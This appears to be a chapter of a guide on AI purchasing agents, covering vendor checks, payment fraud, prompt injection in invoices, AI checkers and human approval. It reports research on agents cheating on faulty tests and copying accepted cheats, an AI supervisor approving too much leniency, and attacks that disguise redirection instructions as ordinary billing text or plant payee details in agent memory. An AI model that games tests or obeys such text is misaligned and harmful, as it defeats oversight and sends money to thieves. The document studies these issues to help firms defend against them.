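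Sealed bidding works well with AI agents and costs almost nothing. The purchasing software holds all offers until the deadline and then releases them together, so the agent can't accept the first one early or leak one vendor's price to another while it negotiates.

Some purchases, such as design work, need judgement that a formula can't supply. For these, the firm can show the agent the offers in random order. Telling the agent to ignore the order isn't enough, because the models in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* still favoured offers at the top after being told this. Random order gives every vendor the same chance of a good position, but in any single purchase a vendor may still win because its offer happened to be well placed.

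Comparing repeated runs makes the choice depend less on luck. For example, an agent might pick the better of two offers 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. A single run with the offers in random order would be right 75% of the time. If the firm runs the agent once in each order and the runs are independent, both runs pick the better offer 54% of the time and both pick the worse one 4% of the time. When the runs agree, they are right about 93% of the time. They disagree in the other 42% of cases, which a person can decide.

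Comparing repeated runs wouldn't have caught the planted instructions, because all ten runs chose the same wrong product. It would be more revealing to run the agent once with the vendors' descriptions and once with only the structured fields. If the winner changes, someone should read the descriptions. The firm should also keep a set of old offers and rerun them whenever its software company changes the model, since *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that updates can drastically change which products an agent prefers.

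Declarations of interest still matter for the people who write the agent's instructions or set the weights. They can favour a vendor less noticeably than a buyer could, because the agent will repeat the preference in every purchase. The firm should also ask the company that sells the agent whether it takes referral fees or advertising money from vendors.

The rule that requesters don't pick vendors needs a small change too. An agent normally does what the request says, so a team lead who asks for one exact model has effectively chosen the vendor. The team lead should describe what the equipment has to do, and any requirement that only one vendor can meet should need the operations manager's approval.

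## How can an agent know whom it is paying?

Suppose the scoring rule has picked vendor C, at $4,100. Before the firm pays, it needs to know that C is a real business it may legally deal with, and that the bank account on the invoice belongs to C. The invoice can't prove either, because whoever wrote it could have typed any name and any account number. An employee would have the same problem as an agent, and both need evidence from outside the invoice.

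### Checking a new vendor

Onboarding is the accountants' term for checking a new vendor and adding it to the books. In the 40-person firm, the finance manager starts by looking C up in the official company register and comparing the registered name, number and address with the ones C gave. This rules out companies that don't exist, but a thief can register a shell company for a small fee and pass the check.

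The next check is the tax number, which a US vendor normally provides on a form called a W-9. A firm that has to report its payments can ask the IRS whether the name and number match. A match proves that the business exists, but not that the person sending the emails works there, since many companies' tax numbers are easy to find.

The finance manager then screens C against sanctions lists, which name people and companies that the firm may not do business with. In the United States, the Treasury can penalise a firm for paying a sanctioned company even if the firm didn't know about the sanctions. The lists change, so the firm has to repeat this check for existing vendors.

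A company's ownership matters partly because of sanctions. Under US rules, a company is off limits if sanctioned people together own at least half of it, even when its own name isn't on the sanctions list. The owners' names may also reveal a conflict of interest.

The firm should also compare C's address, phone number and bank account with those of its employees, although this won't catch an employee who uses a friend's account. Payroll data is sensitive, so it's better for the payroll software to run the comparison and report only the matches.

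All of these checks are about the company, so a fraudster who impersonates a real company will pass them. The firm therefore needs separate proof that the bank account belongs to C. A letter from the bank is easy to forge. Some firms send a few cents and ask the vendor to report the exact amount, but this proves only that the person answering controls the account, and that person may be an impostor. It is safer to confirm the account by phoning C on a number from an independent source.

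Finally, someone who can't release payments enters C in the vendor master file. In this firm, that is the finance manager.

An agent can do much of the work of checking a vendor, such as searching registers and chasing missing forms, but it shouldn't vouch for a vendor based on the vendor's own paperwork. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks that plant instructions in documents AI models use for industrial tasks. The attacks succeeded in 62.8% of the procurement trials, and in 74% of those that tried to make the model record something false. Ordinary software should therefore query the register and the sanctions list and save the results itself, so the vendor's file doesn't depend on the agent's summary.

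### When a vendor changes its bank details

Firms do most of the paperwork when they onboard a vendor, but a later change of bank details is more dangerous. By then the vendor has passed every check and the firm expects its invoices. The amounts look normal and the goods really arrive, so the invoice matches the order and the delivery record. A fraudster who changes the account number can therefore divert a payment that is otherwise genuine. The firm may not discover the theft until the vendor asks about the missing payment, and may then have to pay again.

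This is a common form of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses by email as a vendor, boss or colleague to get money sent to the wrong place. The criminal may break into the real person's mailbox or just use a similar address. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints about business email compromise in 2025, with losses of about $3 billion. That is about $123,000 per complaint, roughly six times the average for all the internet crimes in the report. Most of the money went by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). The $3 billion includes other schemes, such as fake requests from a boss, and leaves out losses that victims didn't report.

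In the best-known case, Google and Facebook lost more than $120 million. The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes the scheme in a 2019 press release, *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*. Evaldas Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia with the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. From 2013 to 2015, employees of the two companies received emails that seemed to come from the manufacturer's staff, and they followed the instructions to send money the companies owed for genuine goods to the new accounts.

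The press release doesn't name the companies. WGBH's *Man Pleads Guilty to Phishing Scheme That Fleeced Facebook, Google* (2019) identifies the manufacturer as Quanta Computer of Taiwan and says the scheme also used forged invoices and contracts. CyberScoop puts the losses at $99 million for Facebook and $23 million for Google. Rimasauskas also had forged documents submitted to banks to explain the large transfers.

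Both victims presumably had enough staff to divide duties. Extra approvers don't help much against this fraud if they all look at the same false instructions.

### Calling the vendor back

The standard defence is to phone the vendor on a number the firm had before the request arrived. Nacha sets the rules for US bank-to-bank ACH payments. Its *Business Email Compromise Response Action Plan* (2024) tells staff to look up the number in an internal or public directory rather than use one the sender supplies.

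A call-back works because the confirmation comes through a channel the fraudster doesn't control. Someone who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can copy its letterhead, write in the right tone and answer every follow-up email. But they can't answer the phone on the supplier's accounts desk unless they also take over the line or have an accomplice there. The check doesn't depend on anyone's ability to spot a fake, so it still works when AI makes fakes more convincing.

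An incoming call from "the vendor" proves little, because a fraudster can choose when to call and may use a cloned voice. A patient fraudster could also ask the firm to update a vendor's phone number in March and its bank account in April, so that the firm's call to check the new account reaches the fraudster. The firm should therefore protect the contact details in its vendor master file as carefully as the bank details, and confirm a new phone number by calling the old one.

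It also helps to ask C to read out the new account number, because a busy clerk may just say yes if the finance manager reads it out and asks whether it's right. MOREnet's *Verify Before Trust*, a set of tips for financial staff, recommends documenting every check and having a second person review any update to a payment account.

Calls are cheap compared with the losses. If a call takes ten minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, it costs $10. Using the FBI's figure of $123,000 for the average loss, calling about every change would pay for itself if one request in 12,300 was fraudulent and the call caught it. This ignores the cost of delay, and a small firm's average loss may be much lower, but the margin is wide.

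### When the bank checks the name

Banks traditionally sent transfers by account number and ignored the name. A payer could enter a supplier's name with a thief's account number, and the money would go to the thief.

Since 9 October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to compare the payee name a customer enters with the name on the account before the customer authorises a euro transfer. The bank tells the customer whether the names match, nearly match or don't match, and the customer can still go ahead. Business customers can opt out when they submit payments in batches. Automated systems often pay in batches, so a firm that uses an agent should not opt out.

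The UK's largest banks introduced a similar scheme, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020, and the regulator later extended it to most other banks. A firm elsewhere may have to buy an equivalent service from its bank.

It's hard to measure how much fraud these checks prevent, because banks have added other protections over the same years and fraudsters who expect a name check can switch to a different scheme. A fall in one type of fraud therefore doesn't show the checks' overall effect.

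Name checks can also miss a fraudster who uses the supplier's name. Rimasauskas gave his company the same name as the real supplier, Quanta, so his accounts would probably have passed. A call to Quanta on its usual number would have exposed him.

An agent shouldn't be able to dismiss the bank's warning. If the names don't match, the payment software should block the transfer. A near match, such as a missing "LLC", can go to the finance manager.

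### Bills that fool agents

A vendor can use prompt injection to win a ranking, and a fraudster can use it to divert a payment. An agent that pays bills can't defend against this by ignoring every instruction it finds in documents, because a bill includes instructions on how much to pay, by when and to which account.

In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences against prompt injection and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. They also found that many defences do well on existing tests by suppressing the material the agent reads, but these defences fail when the task depends on that material.

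*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a plausible bill can get past an agent's defences. In one simulation, a user asked an agent running on GPT-4o-mini to pay a December bill that an attacker had altered. A filter called PIGuard removed sentences that looked like commands to an AI. When the attacker wrote an explicit command, PIGuard deleted nearly all of it and the attack failed.

Another AI model then rewrote the text as ordinary billing details, including a notice that the payee's account had changed, a common tactic in business email compromise. None of it read like a command, so PIGuard let all of it through. The agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

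The rewriting model had no information about the agent or the filter except how often each version of an attack succeeded, and it had six rounds to improve. Across simulated banking, messaging and travel tasks, rewriting raised the success rate against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 0% to 4.6%. Against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a more capable model, 8.2% of the rewritten attacks succeeded overall and 13.2% succeeded in banking tasks. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks that DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

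With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but it makes sense. An agent told to "pay C $4,100 for order 212" can check the invoice against that instruction, which it can't do if a manager just tells it to deal with whatever is in the inbox.

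Models also differ a lot. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a similar set of tasks using seven fixed attack templates. It also tested converting each document into a picture before the agent read it, because models are less likely to obey instructions in a picture. Six of the ten are shown here.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, document as text | Attacks that succeeded, document as picture |
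|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1% | 41.5% |

The low scores on the fixed test understate the risk. Zhang and colleagues also used two automated attackers that adapted to the model, paid seven human experts to spend 144 hours trying to break it, and pooled all the attacks they found. With text documents, Claude Haiku 4.5's worst-case failure rate on banking tasks was 97.6%, compared with 1.5% across all tasks in the fixed test. Using pictures instead reduced the worst-case rate to 9.5%, which is still far too high for a system that pays invoices.

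These tests have limits. The money was simulated, and newer models have replaced most of the ones tested. The altered December bill asked for only one cent, and an agent might be more suspicious of a large sum. The attackers in the tests could also try many versions of an attack, whereas a real fraudster risks alerting the firm with each failure.

Better models won't fully solve the problem, because a false claim can look exactly like a true one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one email of each pair, the clause claimed some kind of authority, such as an earlier approval. Two filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at picking out these emails, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

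One argument is that an agent can't tell a false approval from a real one without evidence from outside the message, so any fixed rule will let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests. For payments, blocking a legitimate request is usually the better mistake, because a two-day wait for a phone call annoys a vendor, while a transfer to a thief may be impossible to recover.

### Keeping the agent out of the vendor file

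The firm can let its agent pay vendors without letting it choose which bank accounts receive the money. To pay C, the agent sends the payment system C's vendor number, the invoice number and the amount. The system looks up C's bank account in the master file. The agent's request has no field for an account number, so the agent can't pass on a false one from an invoice.

| Action | May the agent do it? | Who or what decides |
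|---|---|---|
| Propose a new vendor | Yes | Finance manager checks it, operations manager approves |
| Propose new bank details | Yes | Finance manager calls the vendor, operations manager approves |
| Change the vendor master file | No | Finance manager, after that approval |
| Request payment to an approved vendor | Yes, within its spending limits | Payment system |
| Supply the account number | No | Payment system reads it from the file |
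| Dismiss a name mismatch | No | Finance manager |

If the account on an invoice differs from the one on file, the software should hold the payment and tell the finance manager. The agent can't make an exception and pay the new account.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao et al., 2026) tested a similar rule. Before an agent can send money, a simple program checks where the payee's details came from. They must appear in the user's request, in a protected record, or in a message from a sender the user named and the system can authenticate. No AI judges whether the document looks honest, so an attacker can't get past the check by wording it more convincingly.

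In one set of simulated tasks, attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 49.6% of the time without protection and 0.3% of the time with the rule in place. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 46.7% to 36.7%.

In one of the failures, the user had asked the agent to collect an electricity bill from the company's website and pay it. The payee's account appeared only in the bill, so the program refused the payment even though the bill was genuine. A firm would have this problem mainly with new vendors, because its regular electricity supplier would already be in the master file.

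*ROPE*'s protection depends on keeping the protected records free of text that an attacker could have written, so the agent must not edit the vendor file. If a false notice led it to change C's account once, every later payment to the thief would pass the check.

An agent's memory can become an unofficial second vendor file. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes a successful attack on an agent running on a Qwen3 model. A monitor's product page contained a fake answer from the shop asking the agent to save a new payment address in its memory for future orders. After that, the attacker doesn't need to contact the agent again. If payee details come only from the master file, a false note in the agent's memory can't redirect a payment.

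An agent deceived by a false notice may describe the change it proposes as a routine update, so the finance manager should see the original message and the old phone number next to the agent's summary. An AI voice system could make the call, but the finance manager should record the result, because an agent that can mark a change as "confirmed by phone" can in effect edit the file.

The firm won't want to onboard every online shop where the agent buys a cable. For small purchases, it can give the agent a purchase card with a low limit. Card payments are also usually easier to dispute than bank transfers.

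### Honest accounts and dishonest invoices

Even when the account is right, the firm may not owe the money. C could bill for 12 items after delivering 10, or add a fee that nobody agreed to. The identity checks wouldn't detect either problem, because C passed onboarding and the account is really C's.

Software that looks for unusual payments may not flag the fraud either. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, simulated 20 types of payment fraud using data from real agent payments. In six of them, the seller was who it claimed to be. Their detectors flagged only 3% of sessions in which a seller overcharged by 15% to 70%, compared with 6.5% of honest sessions. The overcharging did not stand out because about 15% of honest purchases also cost over 15% more than the quote. The firm has an advantage over these detectors because it can compare the invoice with a fixed-price order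 and the delivery record.

The detectors did little better with diverted payments, flagging only 6% of sessions in which someone had substituted the payee. But they caught every case when they had to compare a claimed identity with an authenticated one. Each type of fraud had only about 30 test cases, and both researchers work for Gordon AI, which built the detectors. Still, the contrast supports looking up a vendor's account instead of judging whether it seems suspicious.

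Most payments in that data were tiny. The median was $0.007, and one human review cost about $1, or 143 times as much. For a $4,100 invoice, even a $20 review would cost less than 0.5% of the payment.

A manipulated agent could also pay the wrong approved vendor. Most outsiders would gain nothing from this, but a dishonest approved vendor could benefit. The firm should therefore deactivate vendors it hasn't used for a year and require a new call-back before paying them again. This also makes it harder for an employee to revive a forgotten vendor and send invoices in its name.

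The master file is only as reliable as the people who maintain it. The finance manager and the operations manager could agree to add a shell company. The director could also tell the finance manager to skip a call because a payment is urgent, and fraudsters often invent urgency to get such calls skipped. The software can make it harder to skip the call by keeping new bank details inactive until one person has logged the call and another has approved the change.

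## Can one AI agent check another?

In the 40-person firm, the bookkeeper prepares a payment and the director releases it. If an agent took over preparing payments, a second agent could take over releasing them. The second agent would be cheap and fast, and would read every line of every invoice. The firm would still formally be following the maker-checker rule.

The rule works only if the checker meets three conditions. The director has to make different mistakes from the bookkeeper, because otherwise the director will miss whatever the bookkeeper missed. The director also needs evidence that didn't come from the bookkeeper, such as the delivery record that the team lead signed, and must gain nothing from approving a bad payment. Two people in different jobs usually meet these conditions at least roughly, but two copies of the same AI model may not.

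### Two officials and a bribe

Even with people, a second decision-maker can make things worse. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants at the University of Munich, some playing bribers and others playing officials. A briber could offer up to 12 units of play money, which tripled in value when transferred to the official. The official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and do the briber a favour. The favour earned the briber 16 units but cost the official 4 and the public 24.

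In one version, a single official decided. In another, two officials decided together. If they still disagreed after a minute of online chat, the honest choice won, so either official could veto the dishonest one.

Single officials completed a corrupt deal 25% of the time, while pairs did so 47% of the time when each official got the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If the officials in a pair had decided independently, both would have gone along with a deal only about 6% of the time. Schikora attributes the increase to pairs being better at working out what was profitable. Everyone played ten rounds with the same partners, so an official who returned favours could expect more bribes, and arguments about profit displaced arguments about the public.

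Other experiments have given mixed results. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

In Schikora's game, both officials profited from the bribe, and the only penalty was a small fixed cost. A director normally gets no share of the office manager's kickback and can report it, so the maker-checker rule should work better in a firm than it did in the game. An AI checker has nothing to gain from a bribe either. But the officials could also persuade each other, and so can two AI agents that discuss an order.

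### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose an agent gets a share *p* of its orders wrong. The checker misjudges a share *q* of them, either by approving a bad order or by rejecting a good one. A bad order gets through when both are wrong about it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often that happens:

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

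Here *r* is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and rises as more of them occur on the same orders.

Suppose an agent gets 5% of orders wrong and a checker misjudges 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of orders (0.05 × 0.10). A correlation of 0.25 between their errors adds about 1.6 percentage points, for a total of about 2.1%. In 10,000 orders, the firm would approve about 213 bad ones instead of 50.

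Both checkers judge 90% of orders correctly. But of the agent's 500 mistakes, the independent checker catches 450 and the correlated one catches only 287, or 57%. A firm that tested the correlated checker on a random sample of orders would find it 90% accurate and would probably expect it to catch 90% of the agent's mistakes. At a correlation of about 0.69, the checker would catch none of the mistakes and still be 90% accurate.

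Even two models with nothing in common can make correlated errors if both rely on the same forged invoice.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The main early evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The study compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another. On the second leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

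Newer models also tend to make errors on the same cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Across the six frontier models in the study, pairs from different companies shared about as many errors as pairs of Google models did.

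Adding more checkers doesn't help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with those of 100 people per item. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, using the standard formula *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the error correlation. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Panels of people were equivalent to about twice as many independent votes, so human errors overlap too, but less.

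The table applies these correlations to the same agent and checker, with error rates of 5% and 10%.

| Error correlation | Bad orders approved per 10,000 | Agent's mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 50 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 213 | 57% |
| 0.39 (nine models in Kohli) | 305 | 39% |
| 0.56 (three frontier models in Hossain and colleagues) | 416 | 17% |

Both studies are only rough guides to purchasing, because the models judged the same material side by side. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between a purchasing agent's errors and its checker's. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may overlap more when one model judges another's work.

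A weaker checker can be more independent. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were wrong 34% of the time. Suppose the firm's agent gets 500 orders in 10,000 wrong. A frontier checker with an 8% error rate and a correlation of 0.56 with the agent's errors would let 371 of them through, while the small model would let 242 through. But the small model would also reject about 3,160 good orders, compared with about 430 for the frontier model. Someone would have to review every rejected order, and would probably soon stop reading them carefully.

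### Does a different developer help?

In a November 2026 test by Gorbett and colleagues, using a checker from another developer, as is commonly advised, made little difference to how often both models accepted a false claim. The test used 15 open models from five families, which judged whether claims were true or false. One method read each model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. With this method, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

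This follows from the formula, whose first part, *pq*, depends only on how often each model is wrong. These models were wrong about a fifth of the time, so *pq* made up roughly half of the shared errors. A purchasing agent ought to be more accurate than that. At error rates of 5% and 10%, the correlation accounts for about three-quarters of the bad orders that get through, and cutting it from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce them from 285 to 220. Using models from different developers may therefore help a firm more than this study suggests.

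The share of false claims that both models accepted also varied by pair, from 0.5% to 29%. A firm can't tell from the brand names where its own pair falls in that range.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to the maker-checker arrangement, because some of the reviewers were the same model that produced the work. Song used 30 items, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Across 900 sessions, Opus 4.6 and three models from other developers looked for the errors.

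Two reviews by the original model, each in a fresh session, found 64 of the 150 errors, or 42.7%. Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised this to 85, or 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from pairing different models. A lightweight Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model.

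The model that wrote the work reviewed it only slightly better in a fresh session than in the original one, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Asking it for a second review made the results worse.

Song's study has some weaknesses. A program matched the reviewers' complaints to the planted errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Song also couldn't verify the records of the same-model reviews. The 56.7% comes from one of the better pairings; across all runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and same-model pairs found 30% to 43%. Even the best mixed pair missed 65 errors, so a firm that adds a second model will still miss many.

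### An AI boss with the same blind spots

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's office shop, Anthropic gave the shopkeeping agent Claudius an AI supervisor called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval. Anthropic hoped this would stop Claudius from giving so many discounts and free items.

Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, so the supervision worked by those two measures. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and a refund costs the shop the full price, not just part of it as a discount does. Cash rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Cash's supervision.

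Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Neither objected to the illegal onion contract, for example. They also chatted, sometimes all night, and drifted from business into messages about "eternal transcendence".

Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which led them to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If that is right, the training inclined Cash, the checker, to approve requests even though it had no money to gain from doing so. The agent asking for leniency had the same weakness as Cash because both used the same model.

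A high approval rate from the checker isn't always a bad sign, because a good purchasing agent would submit mostly good orders. A firm should be more worried if the checker approves orders that the purchasing agent shouldn't have placed. The firm can test for this by adding some deliberately bad orders to those the checker reviews.

Another agent, Clothius, helped more than the supervisor did by taking over custom merchandise, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Giving agents separate jobs can improve their work even when having them check each other doesn't.

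### When agents copy an approved cheat

A bad approval can also change what other agents do later. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The agents were told not to cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

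Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Once the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

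An AI reviewer can catch other agents' cheating and still not prevent more of it. In one experiment, a reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw one went on to cheat. They had probably learned a method that passed the test.

A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance also helped less than one would hope, cutting copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record already showed it as accepted.

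All of these tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the percentages won't carry over to purchasing. But the pattern has also appeared among agents working on mathematics. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes cheating that spread through the agents' shared library of accepted proofs.

Purchasing software keeps a record of past orders. Suppose the firm requires three quotes, and a checker approves an order with only two. If other agents look at approved orders to see how the firm does things, they may start submitting two quotes as well. It is safer to give agents the written rules and hide other agents' orders, except for the totals and stock levels they need to avoid buying things twice. The firm should keep the full record where only people can read it. An agent can't copy an order it never sees,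 though nobody has tested whether hiding rejected work stops agents from copying it.

Restarting the agents after a bad approval may also help. Agents that had seen a cheat get accepted cheated on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

### Acting alone and acting together

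Whether a firm is safer with three agents than with one depends on whether each agent can pay a bill alone. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between replicating authority and separating it. In the paper's example, a bank employee handles complaints and can pay compensation. If the bank gives a colleague the same power, it has replicated the authority, and either employee can make a bad payment alone. If the first employee can only request payments and the colleague can only approve them, the bank has separated the authority, and a bad payment requires both employees.

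Suppose a fraudster sends the same fake invoice to every agent at the firm, and each agent has a 5% chance of falling for it. If three agents can each pay alone and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If two agents must both approve the payment, the chance falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If those two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the chance is about 1.4%, which is still far better than letting any of the three pay alone.

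It can be hard to tell whether a firm's agent can act alone or needs a reviewer. Chen and colleagues examined three coding agents in 13 configurations and worked out who could bring about each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project. In the two modes of OpenAI's Codex that require approval, 279 of the 597 possible outcomes needed both the agent and a reviewer. In Codex's full-access mode, the agent could do everything alone. Another product, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts how the agent edits files, but the agent could still reach every outcome by another route. In several configurations, an agent could also create helper agents with the same powers as its own, without anyone deciding to grant them those powers.

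The firm can work out the smallest group that can get money to a vendor by any route. If an agent needs approval for a bank transfer but also has a company card, it can spend up to the card's limit without approval.

This method counts who has to take part but doesn't measure how independent they are. Codex gets the same score whether the required reviewer is a person or another AI model. A firm could therefore separate authority perfectly and still have two agents approve the same fake invoice.

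### When an AI check is worth having

For many purchasing errors, the best check is ordinary code rather than another AI model. Code can compare a price with the contract, look up a vendor number or add up the month's spending. It isn't prone to the same mistakes as the agent, and a persuasive message can't change its result. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) similarly ranks ordinary code and fixed rules above a second model's judgement for checking AI coding agents.

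The difference is clearest when the rule isn't common knowledge. Zietsman (2026) planted a bug in each of five short programs and had four AI tools, two of them based on Anthropic models, review each program five times without being told the rules. One program broke a rule about medical codes, and none of the tools noticed in any run. Another swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude called the swapped figures correct in all five runs. Automated tests that stated the rules caught every bug.

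Zietsman wrote the tests knowing where the bugs were, so the tests' perfect score isn't impressive. But the AI tools' failures are informative, because no reviewer can check an order against a rule it doesn't have. The 40-person firm's discount with vendor C isn't in any model's training data. An AI checker therefore needs a fixed specification that the purchasing agent can't edit. Here, that specification consists of the contract price, the purchasing policy and the approved vendor list.

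An AI checker could be used for questions that code can't easily answer, such as whether "installation support, phase 2" on an invoice is something the firm ordered, or whether a small café needs 3,000 rubber gloves.

For an invoice from vendor C, the payment software should send the checker the original order, the contract and the delivery record that the team lead signed, each taken directly from the system that holds it. The purchasing agent shouldn't choose the evidence, write the checker's instructions or add a summary explaining why the invoice is fine. The two agents shouldn't be able to communicate. Each check should start in a new session, so that the checker doesn't carry over a bad approval from the previous invoice. Song found that a new session alone helped little, but it requires almost nothing extra.

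The checker should run on a model from a different developer than the purchasing agent's if that model is about as accurate. If the only alternative is much weaker, the firm may do better using the same strong model for both and giving the checker different evidence.

The firm should then test the pair on the agent's mistakes. It could mix 50 orders that the agent got wrong with good ones and count how many of the 50 the checker rejects. If a checker with a 10% error rate catches 45, its errors are close to independent of the agent's. If it catches 29, the correlation is about 0.25. The firm should repeat the test whenever either model changes.

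Even a checker with correlated errors can be worth having. With a correlation of 0.25, the checker in the earlier example would reject 1,074 of 10,000 orders, including 287 real mistakes and 787 orders that are fine. If a person spends ten minutes reviewing each rejection at $60 an hour, the reviews cost $10,740, or about $37 for each mistake caught. The check saves money if the average mistake would cost more than that plus the small cost of running the model.

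A firm shouldn't raise its purchasing agent's spending limit just because a second agent approves the orders. One forged document can fool both agents, so the checker doesn't reduce the most the firm could lose.

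## Which decisions should stay with a person?

An AI checker may share the purchasing agent's mistakes, so a firm may prefer to have a person approve what the agent buys. In the 40-person firm, that person would probably be the operations manager, who already approves purchase requests. The agent would prepare each order, and the manager would click "approve" or "reject".

A manager's approval is useful only if the manager checks the order first. People tend to accept what a computer suggests, and they seem to check less carefully as the number of requests grows. The firm therefore has to choose which orders a person should review.

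### How well people check a computer's work

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in decisions people make with AI, including medical diagnoses. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

In the experiment closest to invoice checking, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The task resembles comparing an invoice with an order. People caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of those that required applying a rule from the instructions. A bookkeeper might likewise notice that $1,400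 has become $4,100 but miss a delivery fee that the contract rules out.

Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Purchasing software may have a similar effect if it requires a written reason for a rejection but not for an approval.

Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but the bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. It may have been too small, or participants may already have been trying their best.

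Professionals may do better than these participants. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while many of the others paid people online to do unfamiliar work. A bookkeeper who knows the firm's contracts is more likely to notice the delivery fee.

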